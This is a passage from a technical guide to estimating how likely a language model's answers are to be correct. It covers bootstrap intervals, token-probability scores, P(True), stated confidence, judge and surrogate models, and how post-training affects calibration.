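| 1,000 | 200 | ±0.04 | ±0.02 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.01 |

Published intervals are similar in size. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.571 from 790 questions, with an interval of 0.526 to 0.617. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports a narrower interval for one score, 0.624 to 0.673, from 1,953 test items. A lead of 0.055, like the one Kim and Kang found for token scores, would be hard to tell from chance with 200 questions but fairly clear with 1,000.

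The number of wrong answers matters as much as the number of questions. If the model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, the margin of error for one AUROC is about ±0.1, no better than with 40 errors in 200 answers. A team with an accurate model will have to grade many more answers or accept that it can detect only large differences in AUROC.

The margin of error for the gap between two AUROCs is usually smaller than for a single AUROC because both scores are tested on the same easy and hard questions. To benefit from this, the team should use a *paired bootstrap*. It draws a random sample of questions from the test, equal in size to the test and with repeats allowed, then computes both AUROCs on that sample and subtracts one from the other. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) plans a paired comparison of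 this kind with about 500 cases, assuming AUROCs near 0.80 and an error rate of 30%, and about 800 if performance turns out lower.

If the test contains several answers to the same question, or several versions of one prompt, the team should draw whole groups, as *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does with 1,508 groups of prompts. Drawing the answers separately would treat ten attempts at one question as independent evidence, which would usually make the interval too narrow.

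## Scoring an answer from its token probabilities

An API that supports log-probabilities returns one for each token in an answer, and the user has to combine them into one confidence score. The basic scores each take one line of arithmetic, but they differ in how they treat long answers, wording choices that don't affect the meaning, and single words with low probability.

Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, and the model correctly answers "About eight minutes". The model gave "About" a probability of 0.60, "eight" 0.90 and "minutes" 0.95. For the first position, the API also returns two alternatives, "Eight" at 0.30 and "Around" at 0.06, which leaves 0.04 for the rest of the vocabulary. (These numbers are invented. The example treats each word as one token and ignores the token that ends the answer.)

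| Score | Formula, for token probabilities p₁ to pₘ | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ | 0.513 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m) | 0.80 |
| Perplexity | 1 / length-normalized likelihood | 1.25 |
| Minimum token probability | the smallest of p₁ to pₘ | 0.60 |
| Token entropy, at one position | −Σ p(v) ln p(v), over every token v in the vocabulary | at least 0.97 for the first token |
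| Top-k entropy, at one position | the same sum over the k most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.83 for the first token, with k = 3 |

High values mean confidence for the two likelihoods and the minimum. For perplexity and entropy, high values mean doubt.

### Likelihood, length and perplexity

*Sequence likelihood* is the probability that the model would write exactly this text if every token were sampled at temperature 1. Its logarithm here is −0.511 − 0.105 − 0.051 = −0.667. Many papers drop the minus sign and call the result the negative log-likelihood.

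Sequence likelihood is biased against long answers because each extra token can only lower it. Three tokens with a probability of 0.90 each give a likelihood of 0.73, while a hundred tokens at 0.98 give 0.13, even though the model was more confident in each token of the longer answer. A threshold on sequence likelihood will flag most long answers.

*Length-normalized likelihood* corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It equals e raised to the average log-probability, which here is −0.667 / 3 = −0.222, so the score is e^−0.222 = 0.80. *Perplexity* is its reciprocal, here 1.25, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step. It is 1 for complete certainty and has no upper limit. Because the two scores are reciprocals, they rank answers identically and have the same AUROC, so a team needs to test only one.

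Averaging can hide a single low-probability token. If an answer has 49 tokens with probability 0.99 and a wrong name with probability 0.20, its length-normalized likelihood is 0.96, compared with 0.99 if the name had also been at 0.99. Most tokens in a sentence are routine words that the model can predict whether or not it has learned the fact.

On short answers, normalizing for length may make the score less accurate. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, compared plain and length-averaged negative log-likelihood on five older open-weight models and three sets of factual questions. The plain version had an average AUROC of 0.715, against 0.646 for the length-averaged version, and did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. But they graded the answers by word overlap (ROUGE-L), which favors scores that penalize length. The true gap may be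 smaller, so both versions are worth testing.

### The weakest token and the alternatives

*Minimum token probability* would catch the wrong name above, since it gives that answer a score of 0.20. Some papers use the maximum negative log-probability, which ranks answers the same way. The minimum is also sensitive to length, because a longer text has more tokens that could be unlikely for harmless reasons. In the sunlight example, the least likely token is "About", which has nothing to do with whether eight minutes is right.

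*Token entropy* measures how widely the model spread its probability at one position. To score an answer, users average the entropy over all positions or take the highest value. Entropy can distinguish cases where the chosen token has the same probability. If a token has probability 0.60 and a single rival has 0.40, the entropy is 0.67. If the token has 0.60 and forty rivals have 0.01 each, it is 2.15. But entropy does not depend on which token the software picked. If a random draw picks a token with probability 0.01 over one with 0.99, the answer may have gone wrong, yet the entropy at that position is only 0.06.

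Full entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which commercial APIs do not return. *Top-k entropy* uses only the tokens they do return. In the example, dividing 0.60, 0.30 and 0.06 by their sum gives 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625, which have an entropy of 0.83. The true entropy is higher because this calculation discards the remaining 0.04. Treating the remainder as one extra token gives 0.97, the lowest the true entropy could be. If forty tokens shared the remainder equally, the true entropy would be 1.11.

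*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) measured 12 models and found that the top 20 tokens covered 95% to 99.7% of the probability, while the top 5 covered 88% to 98%. A team should use the same number of top tokens for every answer, because including more of them usually raises the entropy. The score can be useless if the model doesn't return the alternatives. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token when asked for five. After rescaling, a single candidate has a probability of 1, so the entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

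### One meaning, several wordings

The sunlight answer's sequence likelihood of only 0.51 understates the model's confidence in the fact, because token scores measure only the wording that the software chose. The model could also have written "Eight minutes" or "Around eight minutes". If the later words keep their probabilities, these two answers have likelihoods of 0.285 and 0.051, so the model gave the meaning "eight minutes" a total probability of at least 0.85.

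The easiest remedy is to restrict the answer's wording in the prompt. Asking for "only the number and the unit" would mostly prevent probability from being split between "About" and "Eight".

Another remedy is to give less weight to words that matter less. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, proposed a method known as SAR. They show an answer, "density of an object", in which the word "of" accounts for much of the uncertainty, although "density" carries the meaning. To find out how much a token matters, SAR deletes it and has a separate language model compare the text before and after:

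relevance of token i = 1 − similarity(full text, text without token i)

Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights w₁ to wₘ that add up to 1. The score is then a weighted average of the negative log-probabilities:

token-level SAR = −(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₘ ln pₘ)

If "About", "eight" and "minutes" had weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the score would be 0.124. That is equivalent to a per-token probability of 0.88, compared with 0.80 without the weights.

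Weighting tokens helped only slightly when Duan and colleagues tested four chat models on two sets of questions, with five answers to each question. Token-level SAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for plain sums of negative log-probabilities and 0.644 for length-normalized scores. Most of the improvement came from a second step, which raises the probability of each answer according to how similar it is to the other answers and how likely those are. That step alone reached 0.727, and the full method reached 0.724. SAR is therefore unlikely to help much when a user generates only one answer, and it needs an extra comparison for every token. These results also relied on ROUGE-L for grading.

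### P(True): asking the model to judge its answer

*P(True)* avoids the problem of wording by moving the measurement to a new question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. A second prompt repeats the question, shows the answer as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
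3. The user reads the probability of the option "True" from the first token of the reply, instead of reading the reply itself.

"About eight minutes" and "Eight minutes" should now get similar scores, because all of the model's confidence in either one goes to the same option. The method requires a second request, but only one token of output from it.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, word prediction, arithmetic, math problems and programming. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the average answer, and the difference grew with model size. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 0.5. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers, but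 less on programs and worked math solutions.

Newer models do reasonably well without examples. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked five open-weight models "Is this answer correct?" and computed P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), which excludes any probability given to other words. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" has 0.18, the score is 0.80. On trivia questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 depending on the model. The raw scores were too extreme to use as probabilities, with an ECE between 0.18 and 0.41.

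One reason for the overconfidence is that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers twice, once as the model's own message and once as the user's. When the answer appeared as the model's own, P(True) averaged 0.158 higher and the ECE was 0.098 worse. A team can therefore improve calibration simply by putting the answer in the user's message. The AUROC needs a separate check, since lowering confidence for all answers does not necessarily help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

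### Labels and formatted output

When a model picks one of a few labels, the label's own probability is a direct measure of the model's confidence. The main mistake is to score the formatting along with the label. Suppose a program sorts customer emails and the model returns {"category": "refund"}. If the brackets, quotation marks and field name take eight tokens at 0.999 each and the label is one token at 0.60, the length-normalized likelihood of the whole reply is 0.94, which overstates the model's confidence in the label.

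To find the label's tokens, the program joins the returned tokens, locates the label in the resulting text, and keeps every token that overlaps it. A token may include a quotation mark as well as the first letters of the label. If two labels begin with the same token, that token doesn't distinguish them. Using single letters such as A, B and C as labels avoids this problem, and Kadavath and colleagues expect calibration to be easier when each option is one token. A plain one-letter reply also avoids the fault that made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return no log-probabilities with a fixed format.

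The order of the fields also affects the label's probability. If the model writes an explanation before the label, the explanation may already determine the label, which can then have a probability near 1 even if the explanation is wrong.

Xie and colleagues found that it helps to compare the chosen label only with the other allowed labels:

confidence in label y = P(y) / (sum of P over all allowed labels)

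If the valid labels "refund", "exchange" and "complaint" have probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.02, the confidence in "refund" is 0.60 / 0.82 = 0.73. The remaining 0.18 went to text that is not a valid label. This rescaling improved AUROC on classification tasks by up to 33.1% over the raw probability. If the capitalized "Refund" is also among the alternatives, it makes sense to add its probability to that of "refund" before rescaling.

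An allowed label may be *missing from the top k*. Xie and colleagues requested the top 20 tokens and counted missing labels as 0, which is nearly always harmless with a list that long. With a shorter list, the largest possible error can be calculated, because a missing token cannot be more likely than the least likely token in the list, or have more than the leftover probability. Suppose the API returns only "refund" at 0.70 and "exchange" at 0.25. The missing label, "complaint", can have at most 0.05, so the confidence in "refund" is between 0.70 and 0.74. If neither "Yes" nor "No" appears in a P(True) reply, the formula divides 0 by 0, and the program should record the score as missing.

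Sometimes a token in the answer is not among the most likely tokens the API lists. Most APIs report its log-probability separately, and the program should add it to the list before computing an entropy.

### Training a detector on the whole sequence

All these scores reduce an answer to one number by a fixed rule. Shapiro and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, HALT, to find patterns in the whole sequence of log-probabilities, without using the words themselves. For each token it receives 25 numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, plus five calculated features. These are the average of the 20 values, the rank of the chosen token, the entropy with and without that token, and the change in certainty since the previous token. The network processes the sequence in both directions and computes its output from the 15% of positions that produce the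 strongest response, so that a short uncertain passage still counts in a long text.

HALT was trained on about 60,000 labelled answers and tested on 8,114 others, covering ten kinds of task from summaries to code. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for hallucinated answers and the F1 score for the rest.

| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 34.0 |
| Logistic regression on summary statistics of the log-probabilities | 43.0 |
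| Classifier that reads the text, trained on the same data | 61.9 |
| HALT, one log-probability per token | 59.3 |
| HALT, 20 log-probabilities per token | 67.0 |

HALT's advantage over perplexity is smaller than it looks, because each detector had to use one threshold for all ten kinds of task. Perplexity barely beat giving every answer the same verdict, which scores 32.7. By AUROC, HALT's lead was smaller on two of the source datasets: 70.7 to 63.0 on one and 61.3 to 46.1 on the other. A team that sets a separate threshold for each task should expect a smaller benefit from HALT than the table shows.

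Most of these tests also differ from an API customer's usual situation, because other models had written the answers and Shapiro and colleagues ran them through Llama 3.1 8B to get the log-probabilities. Customers whose provider returns only text could do the same with an open-weight model. When HALT scored answers that Llama had written itself, its AUROC was 0.90 on one reading-comprehension test, 0.65 on a conversational one and 0.59 on summaries. SelfCheckGPT, which compares the answer with 20 more samples, scored 0.65, 0.91 and 0.68 in results from another paper, so neither method was better on all three.

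A team that changes models also has to retrain its detector. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the detector for Llama to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, macro-F1 fell from 67.0 to 54.0, close to the 50.7 from random guessing. Retraining takes 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor, but the team also needs labelled answers and log-probabilities from the new model. This is a considerable risk for customers of a closed model, which may stop providing log-probabilities at its next upgrade.

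### Which score to try first

The best starting point depends on what the model has to produce.

| Output | Score to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A label | Probability of the label, divided by the total for all allowed labels | Ignores formatting and invalid replies |
| A name | Sequence likelihood of the name's tokens | Keeps doubt about the first token visible |
| A number | Sequence likelihood of the digits and the unit | One wrong digit can make the answer wrong |
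| A sentence or more | Lowest probability among names, numbers and other key words, or P(True) for each claim | Averages over all words can hide one error |

The first token of a name often determines the rest. If a model gives "Mo" a probability of 0.40 and then gives "z" and "art" 0.99 each, the product is 0.39, but the geometric mean is 0.73. A low score for a number may only mean that the probability was split between close values. If eight and nine minutes are both acceptable, and each number is a single token, the program can add their probabilities.

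These suggestions follow from the arithmetic rather than from a direct comparison of all the scores, so a team should check them on its own graded answers.

### Confident errors and post-training

None of these formulas can catch a confident error, such as "Sydney" at 0.95. Pawar and colleagues looked at questions where ten sampled answers all had the same meaning. They scored each question by the average top-k entropy and the variation in confidence across the ten answers. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations in this group scored as less uncertain than a typical correct answer.

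*Post-training* has made such errors more common. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. Customers of commercial chat models use the post-trained version. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite it for the contrast between well-calibrated base models and poorly calibrated post-trained ones. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen the same problem at Anthropic in 2022.

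Some later results were more encouraging. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested multiple-choice questions from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. But these are two generations of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

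Recent studies isolate the effect of post-training by testing the base and post-trained versions of the same open-weight model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. From the base model to the post-trained one in chat format, it rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B.

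Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined the most confident answers to 22,267 factual questions. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a length-normalized likelihood of at least 0.95. The post-trained models gave between 560 and 2,061. They also gave more *correct* answers above that level, so the best guide for a user is the share of these confident answers that were right, which follows from the published counts:

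| Model | Confident answers that were right, base | Same, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 75% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 74% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 89% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 97% | 89% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 77% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

If a team accepted every answer scored above 0.95, about 3% of those answers would be wrong with the Qwen3-8B base model and about 26% with the finished model. These figures are approximate because some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. One table reports 1,768 confident errors for the finished model and another reports 924, so the increase over the base model is either 35-fold or 10-fold. The increase appears in every comparison, and it remained when Huang and colleagues removed the chat format.

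The likely cause is the training objective. Suppose 70% of texts continue a sentence with one word and 30% with another. A model trained to predict text does best by giving them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the training instead rewards the first word slightly more than the second, always writing the first word gets the highest reward, so that word's probability moves toward 1. Xie and colleagues make this argument about reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers. They extend it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, keeps the original objective and should do less harm.

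Experiments support this distinction. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring confidence by how often 50 sampled answers shared a meaning. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. Xie and colleagues applied further supervised fine-tuning on seven tasks to a finished Qwen3 4B, which lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Some of the gain in AUROC may come from training on the same kinds of task. DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made the scores less reliable.

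Reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration if the reward includes the model's confidence. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's token-level confidence as the reward and improved calibration on math and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers have little reason to adopt such methods while they judge models mainly by accuracy.

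API customers can correct a closed model's probabilities even though they can't retrain it. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of their post-trained model on three tests by recalculating its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5. For two labels with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, dividing both log-probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling gives 0.76 and 0.24. The right temperature will differ between models. A team can use its own graded answers to find it, or to fit one of the recalibration curves.

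Post-training seems to damage the ranking of answers less than their calibration. The five post-trained models that Xie and colleagues tested had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, despite average ECEs of 0.11 to 0.26. A customer can still use token probabilities to decide which answers to review first, but shouldn't read a probability of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right.

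## Asking a model how likely an answer is to be right

When an API returns only text, the simplest confidence score is one the model writes itself, which papers call *verbalized confidence*. It works with any chat model and adds only a few tokens to the reply. But the model generates this number as text, so it may not match the probabilities the model computed for the answer.

### Ways to ask

Stated confidence comes in three common numeric forms. The samples below are invented.

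| Form | Prompt, after the question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | Give your best guess and the probability (0 to 1) that it is right. | Canberra, 0.90 |
| Several candidates | Give your three best guesses and the probability that each is right. | Canberra 0.85, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.10 |
| A full distribution | List the possible answers and "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1. | Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.12, Melbourne 0.03, none of the above 0.05 |

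In the last two forms, the user takes the candidate with the highest probability as the answer and its probability as the score. Listing other candidates should reduce overconfidence, as it does in people. The probabilities in the second reply add up to 1.25, but their total can't exceed 1 if only one city can be right. The third form prevents this error. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods that need only text. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, but no method was best in every setting.

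Words such as "probably" can also serve as a score once each is given a numerical value. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models pick a phrase from a fixed list that ran from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They first took each phrase's value from a survey of 123 people, then tried replacing it with the share of graded answers that were right when the model chose that phrase. On science questions, this replacement lowered GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.148 to 0.028.

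Alternatively, the model can hedge in its own words, and a second model rates how certain the reply sounds from 0 to 1. "It is probably Canberra" might get 0.7. The rating is meant to ignore whether the reply is correct. Wang and Zhang warn that any stated confidence may reflect a learned writing style rather than the model's knowledge.

### Early results and overconfidence

Two papers from 2023 seemed to disagree about whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. Tian and colleagues tested five chat models trained on human feedback and found that the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten samples. The table shows GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on three sets of questions.

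| Score | Trivia | Science | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Single stated number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated number for the best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The result did not hold for every model. On science questions, a single number stated by Claude 1 was worse calibrated than the samples (0.265 against 0.216).

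A month later, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models were highly overconfident. Most stated confidence values were between 80% and 100%, but accuracy was much lower. Across eight sets of questions, including school math, law and ethics, GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.377 and 0.551, so its stated confidence identified errors only slightly better than chance.

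The two findings are compatible because Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better calibrated than the sampled alternative, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was good enough to rely on. Even in the first paper, GPT-4 was badly calibrated on common misconceptions. Neither result shows that stated confidence beats token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with methods that use a model's internal information, such as token probabilities, and called the gap narrow. Their example was an AUROC of 0.522 without access to that information and 0.605 with it. But 0.522 is almost chance, so in that case the score available to a user without access barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

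### Round numbers, prompts and plausible errors

As in the film-review test, stated confidence usually takes only a few round values. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) counted only eight distinct values from GPT-4 across 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, and half of its answers came with exactly 0.9. The token probabilities of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, took 1,456 distinct values on the same sets. They tried to spread GPT-4's values out by raising the temperature or telling it that it could be less sure, but this didn't help because the answers became less accurate.

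In an extreme case, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 93.6% of school math answers right and gave every answer, right or wrong, a confidence of 100%. The ECE was only 0.064, but because the scores were all the same, a reviewer could not use them to find the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

The wording of the request matters too, though more for calibration than for ranking. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 science questions, its ECE was 0.234 when it gave one answer and its probability in the same reply, 0.340 when it gave the probability in a follow-up message, and 0.065 when it gave four guesses. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve was between 0.68 and 0.77 for all three. Shrivastava and colleagues tried 24 prompts and saw very little difference between them. Their prompts mostly varied the instructions for rating one answer, so asking for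 several candidates probably helps more than rephrasing the request.

A more serious weakness is that models barely distinguish right answers from plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang gave their five small open-weight models a finished answer and let them write only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer another model had given to the same question. They rated the two equally in 46% of pairs and rated the wrong answer higher in 22%. They did give absurd answers low confidence, averaging 0.183 for an answer that was correct for a different question.

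When a model had answered a question wrongly, it also assigned its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. Confidence also varied with the spelling of a correct answer. When a trivia answer had two accepted forms, the main reference form got 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative.

### Token probabilities, numbers and hedging in 80 models

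Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from math to law. One prompt asked each of 80 models for a short explanation, the letter of an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge if it was unsure. All three scores came from the same reply:

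- The *token score* was the length-normalized likelihood of the whole reply.
- The *stated number* was the confidence from 0 to 100.
- The *hedging score* was a rating by Llama 4 Maverick, which read the reply with the stated number removed.

Averaged over all models, hedging scored best on both ranking and calibration, about 10% ahead of the next best score on each. But results differed widely between models. The last row below is an average calculated from the published results for the 14 models that have all three scores and answered more than 75% of the questions correctly.

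| Model | AUROC: token score | AUROC: stated number | AUROC: hedging | ECE: token score | ECE: stated number | ECE: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.162 |
| Grok 3 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not available | 0.755 | 0.747 | not available | 0.119 | 0.118 |
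| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 |
| Average of 14 accurate models | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.106 |

Hedging's lead comes largely from weak models such as Qwen3-0.6B, which answered only 25% of the questions correctly. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often fail to follow the instructions, and that many of the resulting replies are wrong and get low scores from the rating model. For these models, the hedging score therefore works by detecting such replies rather than by measuring the model's uncertainty. Among the accurate models, the three scores are almost equal on average, and the best score varies from model to model.

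The study probably understates what token probabilities can do, because its token score covers the whole reply rather than just the chosen letter. Tao and colleagues also dropped an average of 17% of replies because they could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence, which doesn't require token probabilities, ranked answers better than this token score, but its ECE was more than twice as high. Recalibration can reduce that error if the user has a set of graded answers.

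The hedging score's AUROC also varied by subject, averaging more than 10% higher on math, biology, health and physics than on law, philosophy, history and psychology.

Tests from October 2026 suggest that stated confidence is still unreliable on hard tasks. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) studied *agents*, models that act by writing code or sending commands to other programs. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.598 for a widely used closed model on 139 solutions to programming problems. It did better for three open-weight models, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.77, on a test of commands given over several turns of conversation. They do not name the models.

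### Having another model judge the answer

Another model might find mistakes that a model can't find in its own answers. A *judge* is a model that is given the question and the finished answer and assesses whether the answer is right. The user can ask the judge for a numerical probability that the answer is right. If the judge's API returns log-probabilities, the user can instead ask for a one-word verdict and read the probability of "Yes", as in P(True).

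Zhao and colleagues compared reading a judge's token probability with asking it to state a number from 0 to 100, using the same judge, Qwen3-32B, and the same prompt content. AUROC was higher with the token probability, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets and by 0.02 on the sixth. Since the judge was the same, the gain came from access to its token probabilities. A team whose main model doesn't return token probabilities is therefore better off with a judge that does.

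A judge helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing it. On the 139 programming solutions, a large open-weight model's verdict reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the stated confidence of the model that wrote them. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.13 to 0.33. Across five other datasets, a smaller judge's verdict beat the main model's own assessment by only 0.022, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.043. Replacing stated confidence with a small judge may therefore help little.

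For long tasks, it may help to split the judgment into parts. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) have a model break the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the bug is fixed" and "nothing else broke". A model then states its confidence in each, and the product of these confidences is the final score. If the two claims get 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72. Across three sets of agent tasks, this score was better calibrated than a single overall number from the same model. Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent, which is only approximately true.

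A judge that lacks the same fact as the main model, or has learned the same misconception, will miss the error. In Kim and Kang's test with finished answers, the models were in effect judging answers written by others, and the results show that the benefit of using a separate judge can be small. A judge from the same family as the main model may also prefer answers that resemble its own. Zhao and colleagues used a judge from a different family on the programming test to rule this out.

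### Borrowing token probabilities from an open-weight model

A user can read another model's token probabilities instead of asking for its opinion. Shrivastava and colleagues call this second model a *surrogate*. They took the answer from a closed model, gave the same question to Llama 2 70B, and used the probability Llama gave its own answer as the confidence score for the closed model's answer. The table shows the average AUROC on their 12 sets of questions.

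| Model that answered | Its stated confidence | Llama 2's token probability | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The surrogate helped GPT-3.5 enormously but on its own hardly improved on GPT-4's stated confidence. Combining the two worked better:

combined score = (1 − α) × stated confidence + α × surrogate probability

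Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and the surrogate gives 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on the other. With α = 0.4, the best value for GPT-4, the combined scores are 0.86 and 0.66. Most of the benefit came from breaking ties. GPT-4's AUROC was already 0.692 with α at just 0.001, which barely changes the order of different stated values.

Even a weak model's token probabilities can be more useful than a strong model's stated confidence. When GPT-3.5 supplied the answers, using GPT-4's stated confidence raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by 5.7 percentage points, while using Llama 2's token probabilities raised it by about 13.

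A surrogate model's confidence can help judge another model's answers because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 were right on many of the same questions (a correlation of 0.39), and Llama 2 70B was a better surrogate for GPT-4 than the 13B version, whose correlation with GPT-4 was 0.19. The same overlap limits the method, because a surrogate cannot flag a wrong answer if it also assigns that answer high confidence. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama's AUROC for GPT-4's answers was only about 0.54, while GPT-4's own stated confidence reached 0.665.

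The score also doesn't depend on the main model's answer. If GPT-4 answers "Canberra" and the surrogate answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's answer still gets a score of 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by having the surrogate score the main model's exact output. They give an open-weight model the same context followed by the finished command, and read the probability of each token in the values that the agent filled in, such as an amount or an order number. A common value can have a high probability whatever the user wants, so they also calculate how much the request itself contributes:

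request score = log P(value | context with the request) − log P(value | context without it)

Suppose a refund command contains the currency "USD" and an order number. If "USD" has a probability of 0.95 with the request and 0.94 without it, it adds 0.01 to the score. If the order number has a probability of 0.60 with the request and 0.001 without it, it adds 6.4. An order number the agent invented would add little or nothing.

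On one set of commands, this score had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 for three open-weight agents, 0.07 to 0.28 higher than their stated confidence. Qwen3-32B's yes-or-no verdict on the same commands was close to chance for at least two of the agents. Token probabilities are good at finding a wrong value inside a command, while a verdict is better at finding a command or program that is wrong as a whole. If a team doesn't know which kind of error to expect, Zhao and colleagues recommend averaging the scores. Their method failed on a test where most errors were omissions, because a surrogate has no tokens to score for a step the agent never took.

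Scoring a finished answer requires the log-probabilities of text the user supplies, but commercial chat APIs generally return them only for text the model generates. The team therefore has to run the surrogate itself or find a host that returns log-probabilities for supplied text. It also has to set the threshold using answers from the main model, because scores can depend on how an answer was produced. Kim and Kang found that even when a model scored its own answers, those written under the scoring prompt got a token score 0.187 higher than those written under another prompt.

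Surrogates have done worse at judging whole tasks. King and colleagues scored the last action of each agent run by its length-normalized likelihood under a surrogate. The scores looked well calibrated, but they ranked successful runs above failed ones only about as often as chance would. An agent can write a predictable closing message even if it made a mistake twenty steps earlier, so the probability of its last action may be a poor indicator of whether the task succeeded.

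## Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement

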